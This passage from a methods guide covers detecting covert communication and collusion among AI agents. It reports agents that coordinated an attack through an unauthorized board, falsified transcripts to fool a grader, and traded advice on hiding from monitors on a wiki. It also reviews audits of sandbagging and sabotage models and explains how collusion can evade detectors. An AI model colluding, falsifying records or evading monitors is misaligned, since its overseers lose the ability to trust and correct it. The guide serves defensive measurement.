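The messages may still have had an effect. The data are consistent with anything from a 3-point decrease in agreement to a 7-point increase, and the investigator would need about 6,000 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point increase. It would be more efficient to weaken the default, for example by giving the options unfamiliar names and showing them to each agent in a different random order. If agreement without messages then falls to 50%, a working channel has much more room to raise it.

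### Separating messages from common causes

The following steps apply to any group of agents. The first and fourth require control of the system, but the others need only a detailed log.

1. Close the channel and measure how often the agents still agree. This means blocking every route between them, including shared files and public posts.
2. Compare only cases in which the agents had the same outside information.
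3. Swap partners, and see whether agents agree as often with strangers.
4. Delay messages by a random number of rounds, and see whether the responses move by the same amount.
5. Test whether a message predicts a later action by its addressee better than it predicts the actions of other agents.

The second step can remove an apparent link entirely. Suppose two trading agents each buy on 90% of good-news days and 10% of bad-news days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. Each agent buys half the time, so we might expect unrelated agents to agree on 50% of days. These two agree on 82%, and their actions have about 0.32 bits of mutual information. But they agree on 82% of good-news days and 82% of bad-news days, exactly as two independent agents with the same buying rates would, so the mutual information within each kind of day is zero.

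The investigator should account only for information that the agents had before they acted. Selecting cases by their outcome can make unrelated actions look linked. For instance, if the price jumps only when both agents buy, an investigator who looks only at days with a jump will find that the agents always agree, even if they decide independently.

Swapping partners controls for causes that the investigator can't list, such as habits built into the model. In a log, the investigator can compare an agent's actions with those of an agent from another run that had the same role and information as the original partner. The role matters because a buyer and a seller behave differently whether or not they communicate. If the agent agrees with the substitute as often as with its original partner, a common cause is the likely explanation. In Baronchelli's guessing game, by contrast, agents from the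 same group matched far more often than agents from different groups, even though they all ran on the same model.

Delaying messages helps distinguish coordination from a common cause, because the delay doesn't change when agents respond to a common cause. If an agent normally moves one round after receiving a message, and delaying the message by two rounds also delays the move by two rounds, the message probably prompted the move. A drop in agreement between agents is weaker evidence, since a late message may confuse its receiver.

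For the last step, suppose agent A tells agent B to use the north gate. The investigator can compare B with agent C, which saw everything B saw except the message. The investigator also needs B's earlier movements, because B may already have been heading north. If the agents can be rerun, a stronger test is to replace the message for a single receiver, as described earlier.

When coordinated agents divide up a job, they should do different things, so a measure of agreement would not detect their success. A better measure is how often they finish every part of the job without duplicating work.

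### Time-lagged information and synergy

Time-lagged mutual information measures how much one agent's behavior now reveals about another's behavior later:

I(X_t; Y_{t+ℓ})

Here X_t is the first agent's behavior in round t, and Y_{t+ℓ} is the second agent's behavior ℓ rounds later. A later action cannot have caused an earlier one, so the delay helps establish the direction of any influence. But it doesn't rule out a common cause. If a news report reaches the first agent at nine and the second at ten, the first agent's behavior will predict the second's.

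Another approach asks whether the agents' behavior taken together reveals something that no single agent's behavior does. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the information that two sources have about a target into four parts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Information is redundant if it is available from either source alone, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. In the earlier example, the information is purely synergistic because the color can be determined only by checking whether the two letters match.

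Ordinary mutual information gives only three equations for these four unknowns, so researchers have to choose a definition for one of them. A common choice is to set the redundant part equal to X₁'s mutual information with the target Y or X₂'s, whichever is smaller. Suppose X₁ alone provides 0.3 bits about Y, X₂ alone provides 0.2, and together they provide 0.6. The redundant part is then 0.2 bits, X₁ has 0.1 unique bits, X₂ has none, and the remaining 0.3 bits are synergistic. Other definitions can give different answers from the same data.

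Riedl and Rosas point out that cloned or perfectly synchronized agents can supply only redundant information. Synergy is therefore evidence that a group is doing more than repeating one behavior, but not that a message channel exists.

#### Synergy in groups that exchanged no messages

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl had already found synergy among agents that exchanged no messages. Groups of ten agents had to choose whole numbers that added up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and didn't know how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten responded the same way, the total kept overshooting the target, so they did better when some adjusted more than others.

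Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. One had plain instructions, another gave each agent a character to play, and the last added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One of the study's tests calculates

I(V_t; V_{t+ℓ}) − Σ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+ℓ})

where V is the group's error and X_k is agent k's guess, adjusted for the target. The score is positive if the group's current error predicts its later error better than all the agents' separate contributions added together. It can miss synergy when agents duplicate one another. If ten clones each supply the same 0.2 bits and the group's error also supplies 0.2, the score is 0.2 − 2, or −1.8 bits.

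About 3.5% of the groups passed this test individually at the 5% threshold, which is no more than chance would produce, but a combined test of all the groups was highly significant. An investigator with only one group would therefore have learned little from its score.

Riedl also measured the synergy between pairs of agents, and the results depended on the baseline. The table shows the probability of synergy this high arising by chance under two baselines, with the guesses sorted into three categories.

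| Instructions | Baseline that removes steady trends over time | Baseline of simulated agents searching independently |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Character | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Character, and think about others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

The first two conditions show synergy with the simpler baseline, and the last does not. The pattern reverses with the stricter baseline, which accounts for agents that independently follow the feedback. An investigator who tried only one could have reached either conclusion, depending on which baseline they chose.

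The feedback was also a narrow channel between the agents, because each agent's guess affected the total and every agent then learned up to 1 bit about that total. Blocking direct messages therefore did not isolate the agents. To find out what messages add, an investigator would need to compare synergy with and without messages while keeping the feedback the same.

### Detecting covert collusion

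Agents that collude may try to make their coordination look like coincidence. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) considers agents that belong to different organizations, such as suppliers bidding in the same auctions. A monitor cannot inspect the models and sees only their messages, tool calls and timing. The proposed detector combines five signals:

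- mutual information between an agent's output and the outcome, such as who wins, across many runs
- whether the link between agents and outcomes is stronger than when the agents' identities are shuffled
- differences between the agents' wording and normal text
- patterns in the timing of messages and actions
- patterns in the order and content of tool calls

The detector merges these into one score and compares it with scores from control episodes without collusion. For a false alarm rate of 1%, it sets the threshold so that only 1% of the control episodes score higher. This works only if the new episodes resemble the controls.

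Ghanem describes all the figures in the results tables as "illustrative placeholders" to be replaced by measurements. The detector's error rates are therefore unknown, and the near-perfect scores in those tables are not evidence that it works.

The paper's mathematical limit doesn't depend on those figures. Any detector that sees the same evidence can catch at most this share of collusive episodes:

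false alarm rate + √(ε/2)

Here ε is the relative entropy, in nats, between normal and collusive behavior. With a false alarm rate of 1% and ε of 0.005, no detector can catch more than 6% of collusion cases. Colluders may need little capacity, since naming the winner among eight suppliers takes only 3 bits. They can spread those bits over several sessions or hide them in choices between true statements, such as whether a review opens with a strength or a weakness. Ghanem suggests desynchronizing agents to disrupt collusion, but has not tested this.

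#### Monitors that detect the instruction

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) reports error rates for a different kind of monitor, classifiers that read the agents' internal vectors. It used 2,500 simulated committee discussions and 1,476 simulated code reviews. In the committees, three to eight agents talked for four rounds and then voted. Some had secret instructions to push through the option that the evidence did not support.

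In earlier tests, researchers told some agents to collude and compared them with agents that had no such instruction. A classifier could do well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instruction but refused. The table shows how often each method gave a collusive case a higher score than a comparison case. Guessing would do this 50% of the time.

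| Method and comparison | Collusive case scored higher |
|---|---|
| Reading the votes after the discussion | 99% |
| Published classifier, colluders and refusers | 46% |
| New classifier, colluders and refusers | 100% |
| New classifier, with the instructions removed from the agents' input | 61% |
| Classifier trained on agents that chose freely, with the instructions removed | 73% |

The new classifier's perfect score came mostly from the agents' instructions, because the refusers' input included a sentence saying they had declined. Reading the votes detected nothing before the vote and worked only once the outcome was known.

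The last classifier is better evidence that a monitor can detect the decision to collude, since all the agents in its training data had received the same prompt. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 45% of attempts. Monitors that read the public discussion did worse. The best one based on the agents' public positions caught 5% of attempts at the same false alarm rate. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option before the vote.

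Investigators should examine agents' actions as well as their messages. *Colosseum* (2026) audited groups of agents by measuring how far their actions fell short of the group's goal and by having a language model assess their messages. The two measures sometimes disagreed, so the paper distinguishes direct, hidden and attempted collusion. Adding a private channel could increase collusion even among otherwise benign agents.

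### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated an attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the records. They report that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

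OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The agents found that they could leave messages for one another in the names of folders in a shared software store. The first message was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". In it, an agent identified its task, explained that the program never used the output of the bug the agent was supposed to exploit, and asked for ideas.

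Other agents often seemed to understand messages like this immediately, even though the messages contained very little context. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents had implicit shared context because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. A common cause can therefore help agents communicate, but it can also produce similar effects without communication.

#### Coincidence within the incident

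Some of the similar behavior was probably coincidental. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had begun using a different one about five hours earlier. Later, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and another did the same about five hours after that. The second agent described the idea in its reasoning as a new convention, so the investigators think it invented the mailbox independently. The first clear case of copying came later, when an agent inspected another agent's mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention. Without records of what each agent had read, all three mailboxes could have looked like one idea spreading.

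At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators found no discussion of a shared stopping time and think an outside process probably shut the agents down, although the timing could have looked like a planned withdrawal.

#### Evidence of coordination

The agents' messages are much stronger evidence of coordination than similar behavior alone. One agent sent roughly 10% of the board's assignments while that agent was active. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to it, directly or through others. A sample this small is consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 17% to 48%, and receiving an assignment doesn't prove that an agent carried it out.

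Some messages visibly affected the agents they were addressed to. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea, and the first agent then wrote in its reasoning that it should not send the email. Elsewhere, an agent tried to postpone an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, but appears to have gone ahead after a second agent pressed it to keep its promise. A shared goal of passing the test doesn't easily explain why an agent would give up its own chance of passing.

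The investigators could not rerun these decisions with the messages removed, because about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. They therefore had no direct measure of how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

#### Classifying messages and linking them to actions

The investigators sorted about 1.2 million entries from the board using pattern-matching rules. The rules mostly looked for tags such as "ASK", "HOLD" or "RESULT" at the start of an entry.

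| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Piece of a file | 1,048,169 |
| Information or idea | 37,597 |
| Question or request | 19,327 |
| Result | 6,753 |
| Coordination, such as a plan or veto | 3,854 |
| Automated log | 3,146 |
| Uncategorized | 81,751 |

The rules assigned a type to about 93% of entries, but 87% of the entries were pieces of files, so this figure is little evidence of how well the rules handled ordinary messages. The types also reflect only a message's form, so a "HOLD" message would count as coordination even if every agent ignored it.

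To link messages to their senders, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages that were not files and had AI agents search about 1,300 transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely sender for six more. This is good evidence that the transcripts covered most of the senders.

Linking messages to their receivers' actions was harder. A language model reviewed the transcripts, picked out the most important messages each agent read, and rated how much each one changed the agent's actions. These ratings suggest which messages mattered, but they are a model's judgments, not comparisons with what the agents would have done without them.

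The order of events was also uncertain, because the transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to check the time. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Errors of that size could reverse the order of a message and the action it seemed to cause.

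#### Altered transcripts

Some of the agents had also tampered with their transcripts to fool an automated grader that they wrongly expected to read them. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false records of tool calls. A transcript could show one command while the computer ran another, or show output that the command had never produced.

The alterations the investigators found were all small tests and easy to recognize. But their search missed some known cases, and a more careful alteration would have been harder to detect. An investigator with similar records should check important actions against logs that the agents could not edit, and repeat the main analyses without the altered transcripts to see whether the conclusions change.

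The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. They found errors in its work and warned that its summaries might exaggerate how well the agents had coordinated.

### A message board on a German wiki

Agents can also communicate in public places that few people watch. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents posted for about two months on DseWiki, a largely dormant site about programming. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. About half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI.

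The collective could read enough of the posts to describe them as advice on cheating in tests, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Because this advice was in the visible text, a test for hidden messages would have helped little. The difficulty was finding the site. Its moderators noticed the activity and began deleting pages in June, but the public learned of it only when Reuters reported it in September.

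One agent responded to the deletions by posting directions to a backup page for the others, which is some evidence that the agents used the site to stay in contact. The deletions could also serve as a closed-channel comparison. If agents cheated successfully less often while the pages were down, the advice probably helped them. Someone with OpenAI's records could check this, and could also compare agents that opened a page with agents that had the same task but never visited the site.

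The collective also found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. It inferred that employees had discovered the posts and shut the agents down. The timing alone doesn't prove this, since the agents' tests could have ended for another reason, but unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the activity for weeks.

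## Choosing tests and setting error rates

Investigators rarely have the time or access to run every test, so the choice depends on which of the five claims matters most and on what they can inspect or rerun.

### Tests by access

| Access | Test | Claim it supports | Commonest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | Compare the order of symbols with shuffled copies | Structure | Taking a pattern for language or meaning |
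| Messages and a sample of normal text | Look for differences from the sample | None by itself, though hidden content is one possible cause | Mistaking a new task or software update for hidden content |
| Messages and the sender's states | Measure mutual information or train a classifier | Dependence | Overlooking a common cause |
| Messages, states and actions | Check a translation on unseen messages | Reference | Giving the translation credit for guesses from context |
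| Rerunning the sender | Change one fact that the sender sees | Dependence, and reference if rival meanings predict different messages | Testing only the meanings that came to mind |
| Rerunning the receiver | Swap in real messages from other episodes | Influence | Deleting messages instead, which can disrupt the receiver |
| Rerunning the whole group | Close the channel | Coordination | Leaving another route open |
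| Rerunning a model from edited reasoning | Replace unreadable passages with filler or unrelated text | Influence on the model's own answer | Mistaking the benefit of extra computation for content |
| Running the receiver and an outside reader | Compare how much each gains from the text | Dependence, through hidden content | Choosing a weaker outside reader |
| Model internals | Train a classifier on the vectors | Dependence | Detecting an agent's instructions instead of its decision |
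| Model internals and rerunning | Swap the vectors that a receiver gets | Influence | Using abnormal vectors that disrupt the receiver |

An investigator who can run only one test should usually swap real messages between episodes and measure how well the receiver does its task. If the receiver does worse, the messages probably suited their own episodes, which is evidence that they depend on the episode as well as influence the receiver.

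Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better result. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, in each of 56 language models. They gave an AI agent ten guesses at each model's behavior. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had a tool that gave the model many different texts to continue. Tools that used the model's internals helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that used only text.

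### Planted controls

An investigator can measure a test's error rates only on cases where someone already knows the right answer. Real cases are often too rare for this. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) recreated part of the Hugging Face incident in 1,152 runs with four agents each, and across all the runs only four agents posted a solution to the shared message board.

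Planted controls let analysts estimate a test's error rates. A colleague creates some channels that carry a known message and matched channels that carry none, and the analysts test them all without knowing which are which. The detection rate is the share of message-carrying channels that the analysts flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of empty channels that they flag.

Physicists use the same method. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes a challenge in which organizers could secretly add fake signals to the detectors. The number of fakes could be zero, so the analysts couldn't assume there was anything to find. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) describes a later search in which analysts identified a strong candidate from September 16, 2010, and then learned that it was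 a fake. In *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018), physicists replaced a secret number of real events, between 280 and 840, with artificial ones and restored the originals only for the final calculation.

For messages between agents, the procedure could run as follows.

1. A colleague outside the analysis team swaps real messages between conversations, so that they no longer carry information about their own conversation. These are the empty channels.
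2. The colleague makes more channels in the same way, then adds an invented code for a known fact to some of their messages.
3. The analysts receive all the channels in random order.
4. They run their complete procedure on each channel, including any rules for discarding messages, and record a verdict.
5. The colleague reveals which channels carried the code.

The two kinds of channel should differ only in the planted message. Mohsin and Rahman found that a classifier could score colluders above ordinary agents 88% of the time from message length, speaking order, number of messages and committee size alone. When the comparison agents had received the same instruction to collude but refused, it did so 54% of the time, close to chance.

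A poorly matched comparison can also create an apparent benefit. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4.5 solved slightly more problems when researchers told it to hide its reasoning in a code. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) points out that the instructions for using the code also gave the model extra information about the task. In a new version with a matched comparison, none of the tested models encoded its reasoning.

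#### Audits that used planted controls

Two recent audits of AI systems used blind tests and got very different results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits, such as switching languages. After 160 person-hours, and without being able to retrain the models, the auditors caught one of the two underperforming models but missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, partly because the odd habits looked suspicious. Unreadable messages could mislead an investigator in the same way.

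In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditor identified all five within two hours. The automated auditor's summary alone revealed only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of transcripts hid the evidence. Investigators should therefore read the highest-scoring messages as well as the averages. This test was easier than the first because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

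A detection rate measured on planted messages applies only to similar messages. In AuditBench, the best tool found more than 80% of behaviors that models had learned from documents describing them, but did much worse on behaviors learned from examples. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a test for whether models had seen exam questions during training. The test clearly detected planted questions in only one of two model families.

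Planted messages also help researchers interpret negative results, as in the earlier tests of classifiers. *SteerCheck* (2026) argues that a negative audit cannot be interpreted until researchers show that the test can give a positive result.

A supposedly empty channel may contain real information, so a flag on it may not be a false alarm. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), an AI auditor reported six errors in a document with no planted errors, and the researchers could not tell whether it had invented them or found real ones. Swapping messages between conversations reduces this problem, but if the analysts flag a channel, the colleague should still check it for other explanations, such as a message hidden in the timing.

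### How many controls and messages

A few controls can reveal a bad test but can't prove that a test is good. If analysts flag none of R empty channels, the 95% upper limit on their false alarm rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/R)

| Empty channels, none flagged | Upper limit on the false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Anthropic's auditor correctly cleared two harmless models, but that result is consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 78%. Mohsin and Rahman used 1,900 comparison episodes, so a false alarm rate of 1% meant 19 false alarms. They added almost 2,000 more episodes to estimate detection at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which still allowed only about four false alarms.

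Error rates may also change with the task. When Mohsin and Rahman set a threshold to give 1% false alarms on one task and applied it to another, the actual rates were 2.5% and 4.0%. The investigator should set the threshold again, using harmless messages from the new task.

The investigator also needs enough messages to detect a weak link. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) studied a procedure that looks for features of questions, such as length, that predict a model's errors. It picks promising features using one set of questions and checks them on another. In simulations with 75 questions for each stage, one feature raised the error rate from 40% to 50%, but the procedure confirmed it only 3.7% of the time. For the procedure to confirm the feature 80% of the time, the difference in error rates had to be about 36 percentage points. An investigator can run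 a similar simulation before collecting data to find out how many messages the test needs.

### Correcting for many tests

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real link. An investigator who runs many tests needs a stricter limit than the usual 0.05. Suppose five tests give the p-values in the table, listed from smallest to largest.

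| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.400 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The Bonferroni method divides 0.05 by the number of tests, and here only the smallest p-value passes. Holm's method divides 0.05 by five for the smallest p-value, by four for the next and so on, stopping at the first failure. With this method, two results pass. Both methods keep the chance of even one false finding to at most 5%.

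The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest p-value within its limit and accepts it and all smaller ones, which gives four results here. If the tests are independent, it keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted results at or below 5%. This makes it useful for choosing links to investigate further, but Holm's method is better for a claim that could lead someone to shut a system down.

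Tests often overlap. For example, longer messages also tend to contain more repeated words. To account for this, the investigator can shuffle the data, run every test on the shuffled copy, record the highest score, and repeat this many times. A score from the original data passes if it beats 95% of those highest scores. Repantis and colleagues compared several corrections on the same data and confirmed between two and six patterns depending on the correction, so the investigator should choose one before seeing the results.

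The number of shuffles also limits what a permutation test can show. If b of w shuffled copies score at least as high as the real data, *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the p-value as

(b + 1) / (w + 1)

A permutation test's p-value should be calculated as (b + 1)/(w + 1), where w is the number of shuffles and b is the number of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the original data. With 999 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 0.001. An investigator who runs 100 tests and uses the Bonferroni method to keep the overall error rate at 0.05 needs p-values of 0.0005 or less, which requires at least 1,999 shuffles. Some software reports b/w instead, which can be zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that this is especially dangerous with many tests, because a p-value of zero remains significant after any correction.

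#### Fixing the plan

These corrections work only if the investigator counts every test. A written plan should therefore list the states and message features to test, the rules for discarding messages, the correction, and what result would count against each claim. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) describes a strict version, in which the whole team agrees, before seeing the real data, to accept the result without changing any step.

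Investigators may still discover a mistake. Mohsin and Rahman found that some of their agents' instructions named the wrong option. They published a dated plan for the correction before regenerating the affected discussions, so readers could check that they had not chosen the correction to suit the results.

### When hidden messages are rare

Even an accurate test can be wrong about most of the channels it flags. Suppose 1 channel in 1,000 carries a hidden message, and a test catches 95% of these channels but also flags 5% of the others. Among 100,000 channels, 100 carry a message and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 empty channels. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged channels, or 1.9%, carry a message.

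The same calculation works with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false alarm rate)

Here the odds rise from 1 to 999 to 19 to 999. If the investigator already had good reason to think 1 channel in 10 carried a message, the same flag would raise the probability to 68%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that detect rare attacks on computers. The table shows why, using the same 100,000 channels.

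| Procedure | Real messages flagged | Empty channels flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Test that catches every message | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| Test with 0.1% false alarms | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Original test, then an independent one with the same error rates | 90 | 250 | 27% |
| Original test, then one that shares its weakness | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |

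The second test examines only the 5,090 flagged channels, so it can use more time and computation on each one. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it wrongly flags 5% of the 4,995 empty channels that remain.

In the last row, the second test also has a false alarm rate of 5% overall, but it flags 40% of the empty channels that fooled the first test. This could happen if both tests mistake the time of day for a code. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives a formula that accounts for such overlap. The chance that both tests wrongly flag an empty channel is

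f₁f₂ + c

where f₁ and f₂ are their false alarm rates and c is the covariance, which measures how much their false alarms tend to occur together. Here it is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.0175, or 2%, eight times the rate for independent tests.

Two tests that use the same log are likely to share weaknesses, as are two language models asked whether a text looks suspicious. It is better to follow a test of the log with a replay that swaps messages, because a common cause can create a link in the log but will not make the receiver respond to a swap. Analysts can use planted controls to measure how much the two tests' errors overlap, provided they run both tests on every channel.

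Reducing false alarms usually means missing more messages. *StegoGuard-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) tested a system that rewrites suspicious text to destroy hidden messages. With a detector set to limit false alarms, the system let through almost all messages hidden in the choice of synonyms. A more sensitive setting stopped more hidden messages but also changed about a third of clean responses.

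#### Two million eBay images

After news reports that terrorists were hiding messages in pictures on auction sites, Provos and Honeyman tested two million images from eBay (*Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, 2001). Their detector had raised no false alarms on about 1,500 digital camera photographs, which would put the upper limit on its false alarm rate at 0.2%. But it flagged about 17,000 of the eBay images, or 0.9%. They thought most of these were false alarms, partly because web images were of lower quality than the photographs used to calibrate the detector.

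As a second test, they tried a long list of likely passwords on each of the 15,000 images that seemed to contain messages hidden with a program called JPHide. The passwords unlocked the images they had planted to check the test, but revealed no genuine messages.

This is useful evidence because we can estimate how many messages the search would have missed. The detector caught at least 40% of JPHide messages in trials, and an earlier study found that about a quarter of passwords were easy to guess. If both figures applied to eBay, the search would have found at least 10% of the JPHide messages there. If the two million images had contained 30 such messages, the search would have had about a 96% chance of finding at least one. The search could not rule out a handful of messages, or messages hidden with software the detector didn't recognize.

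### An invented investigation of 2,000 messages

The following case and all its numbers are invented. Two language-model agents run a warehouse with four aisles. One, the scout, watches the aisles and sends messages to the other, the dispatcher, which sends robots to collect goods. The managers find 2,000 messages they can't read, such as "vok 7 tamsel". The messages come from 500 four-message conversations, each about one order.

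**Ordinary causes.** The investigators rerun the scout on a second server. It now writes plain English in 100 conversations, all from the same day, so they blame a server fault and remove the 400 messages in those conversations. They randomly split the other 400 conversations into two sets of 200.

They search the first half by trying 30 combinations of six states and five message features. Three look promising. The first word seems to depend on which aisle is blocked, the last word on whether the order is urgent, and the length on the number of items. The urgency link scores 0.15 bits, while none of 999 shuffled copies scores above 0.10.

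The investigators write down a plan for seven tests on the second half and on new runs: one for structure, three for the promising links, and one each for influence, reference and coordination. They use the Bonferroni method to set the limit for each p-value at 0.05/7, or about 0.007.

A colleague makes 120 control channels from the first half by swapping conversations among orders from the same hour of the day. In 60 of them, the colleague then replaces the first word of 16 of the 200 conversations with an invented code for the blocked aisle. The analysts' aisle test detects the code in 55 of these 60 channels. It flags none of the other 60, which have no code, so the upper limit on its false alarm rate is 4.9%. All the controls reuse the same conversations, so these rates may not apply to another warehouse.

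The urgency test flags 41 of the 60 empty channels, whose messages came from other orders. The investigators find that urgent orders usually arrive in the afternoon and that the scout's most common last words change during the day. The link they found in the first half may therefore have nothing to do with urgency. They change all three tests of the links to shuffle conversations only within the same hour, and record the change in the plan. The revised urgency test flags none of 60 new empty channels.

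The investigators now open the second half. Its messages have a conditional entropy of 2.6 bits, versus at least 3.3 bits in every shuffled copy. The first word and the blocked aisle have 1.02 bits of mutual information, versus an average of 0.12 in shuffled copies, so the word conveys about 0.9 of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four equally likely aisles. Both tests give a p-value of 0.001. The links to urgency and length fail, with p-values of 0.38 and 0.24.

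To test whether the messages influence the dispatcher, the investigators replay each of 150 decisions 20 times with the original messages and 20 times with messages about a different blocked aisle. The dispatcher avoids the blocked aisle in 91% of runs with the original messages and 58% with the swapped ones. The p-value is 0.001.

In the log, the scout always stood next to the obstruction, so the first word might refer to the scout's position. To test this, the investigators create 80 situations in which the scout and the obstruction are in different aisles. According to a dictionary they made from the first half, the first word matches the blocked aisle 71 times, the scout's aisle five times and neither four times. Random words would match the blocked aisle about 20 times.

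The two agents also have to coordinate when they count stock, so that they don't count the same shelf twice. They count no shelf twice in 174 of 200 new shifts with the channel open (87%) and 168 of 200 with it closed (84%). The p-value is about 0.4, and the data are consistent with effects from a 4-point loss to a 10-point gain when the channel is open.

The investigators give the managers this report.

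| Claim | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Structure | Supported. The order of symbols is not random. |
| Dependence | Supported for the blocked aisle. Not supported for urgency or the number of items. |
| Influence | Supported. The dispatcher uses the messages to avoid blocked aisles. |
| Reference | Supported for the first word, which indicates the blocked aisle. The other words have no tested translation. |
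| Coordination | Not supported for stock counting, but a benefit of up to about 10 points remains possible. |

They attach all 30 combinations from the search, the 400 messages they removed, and the original urgency result with the controls that exposed it.
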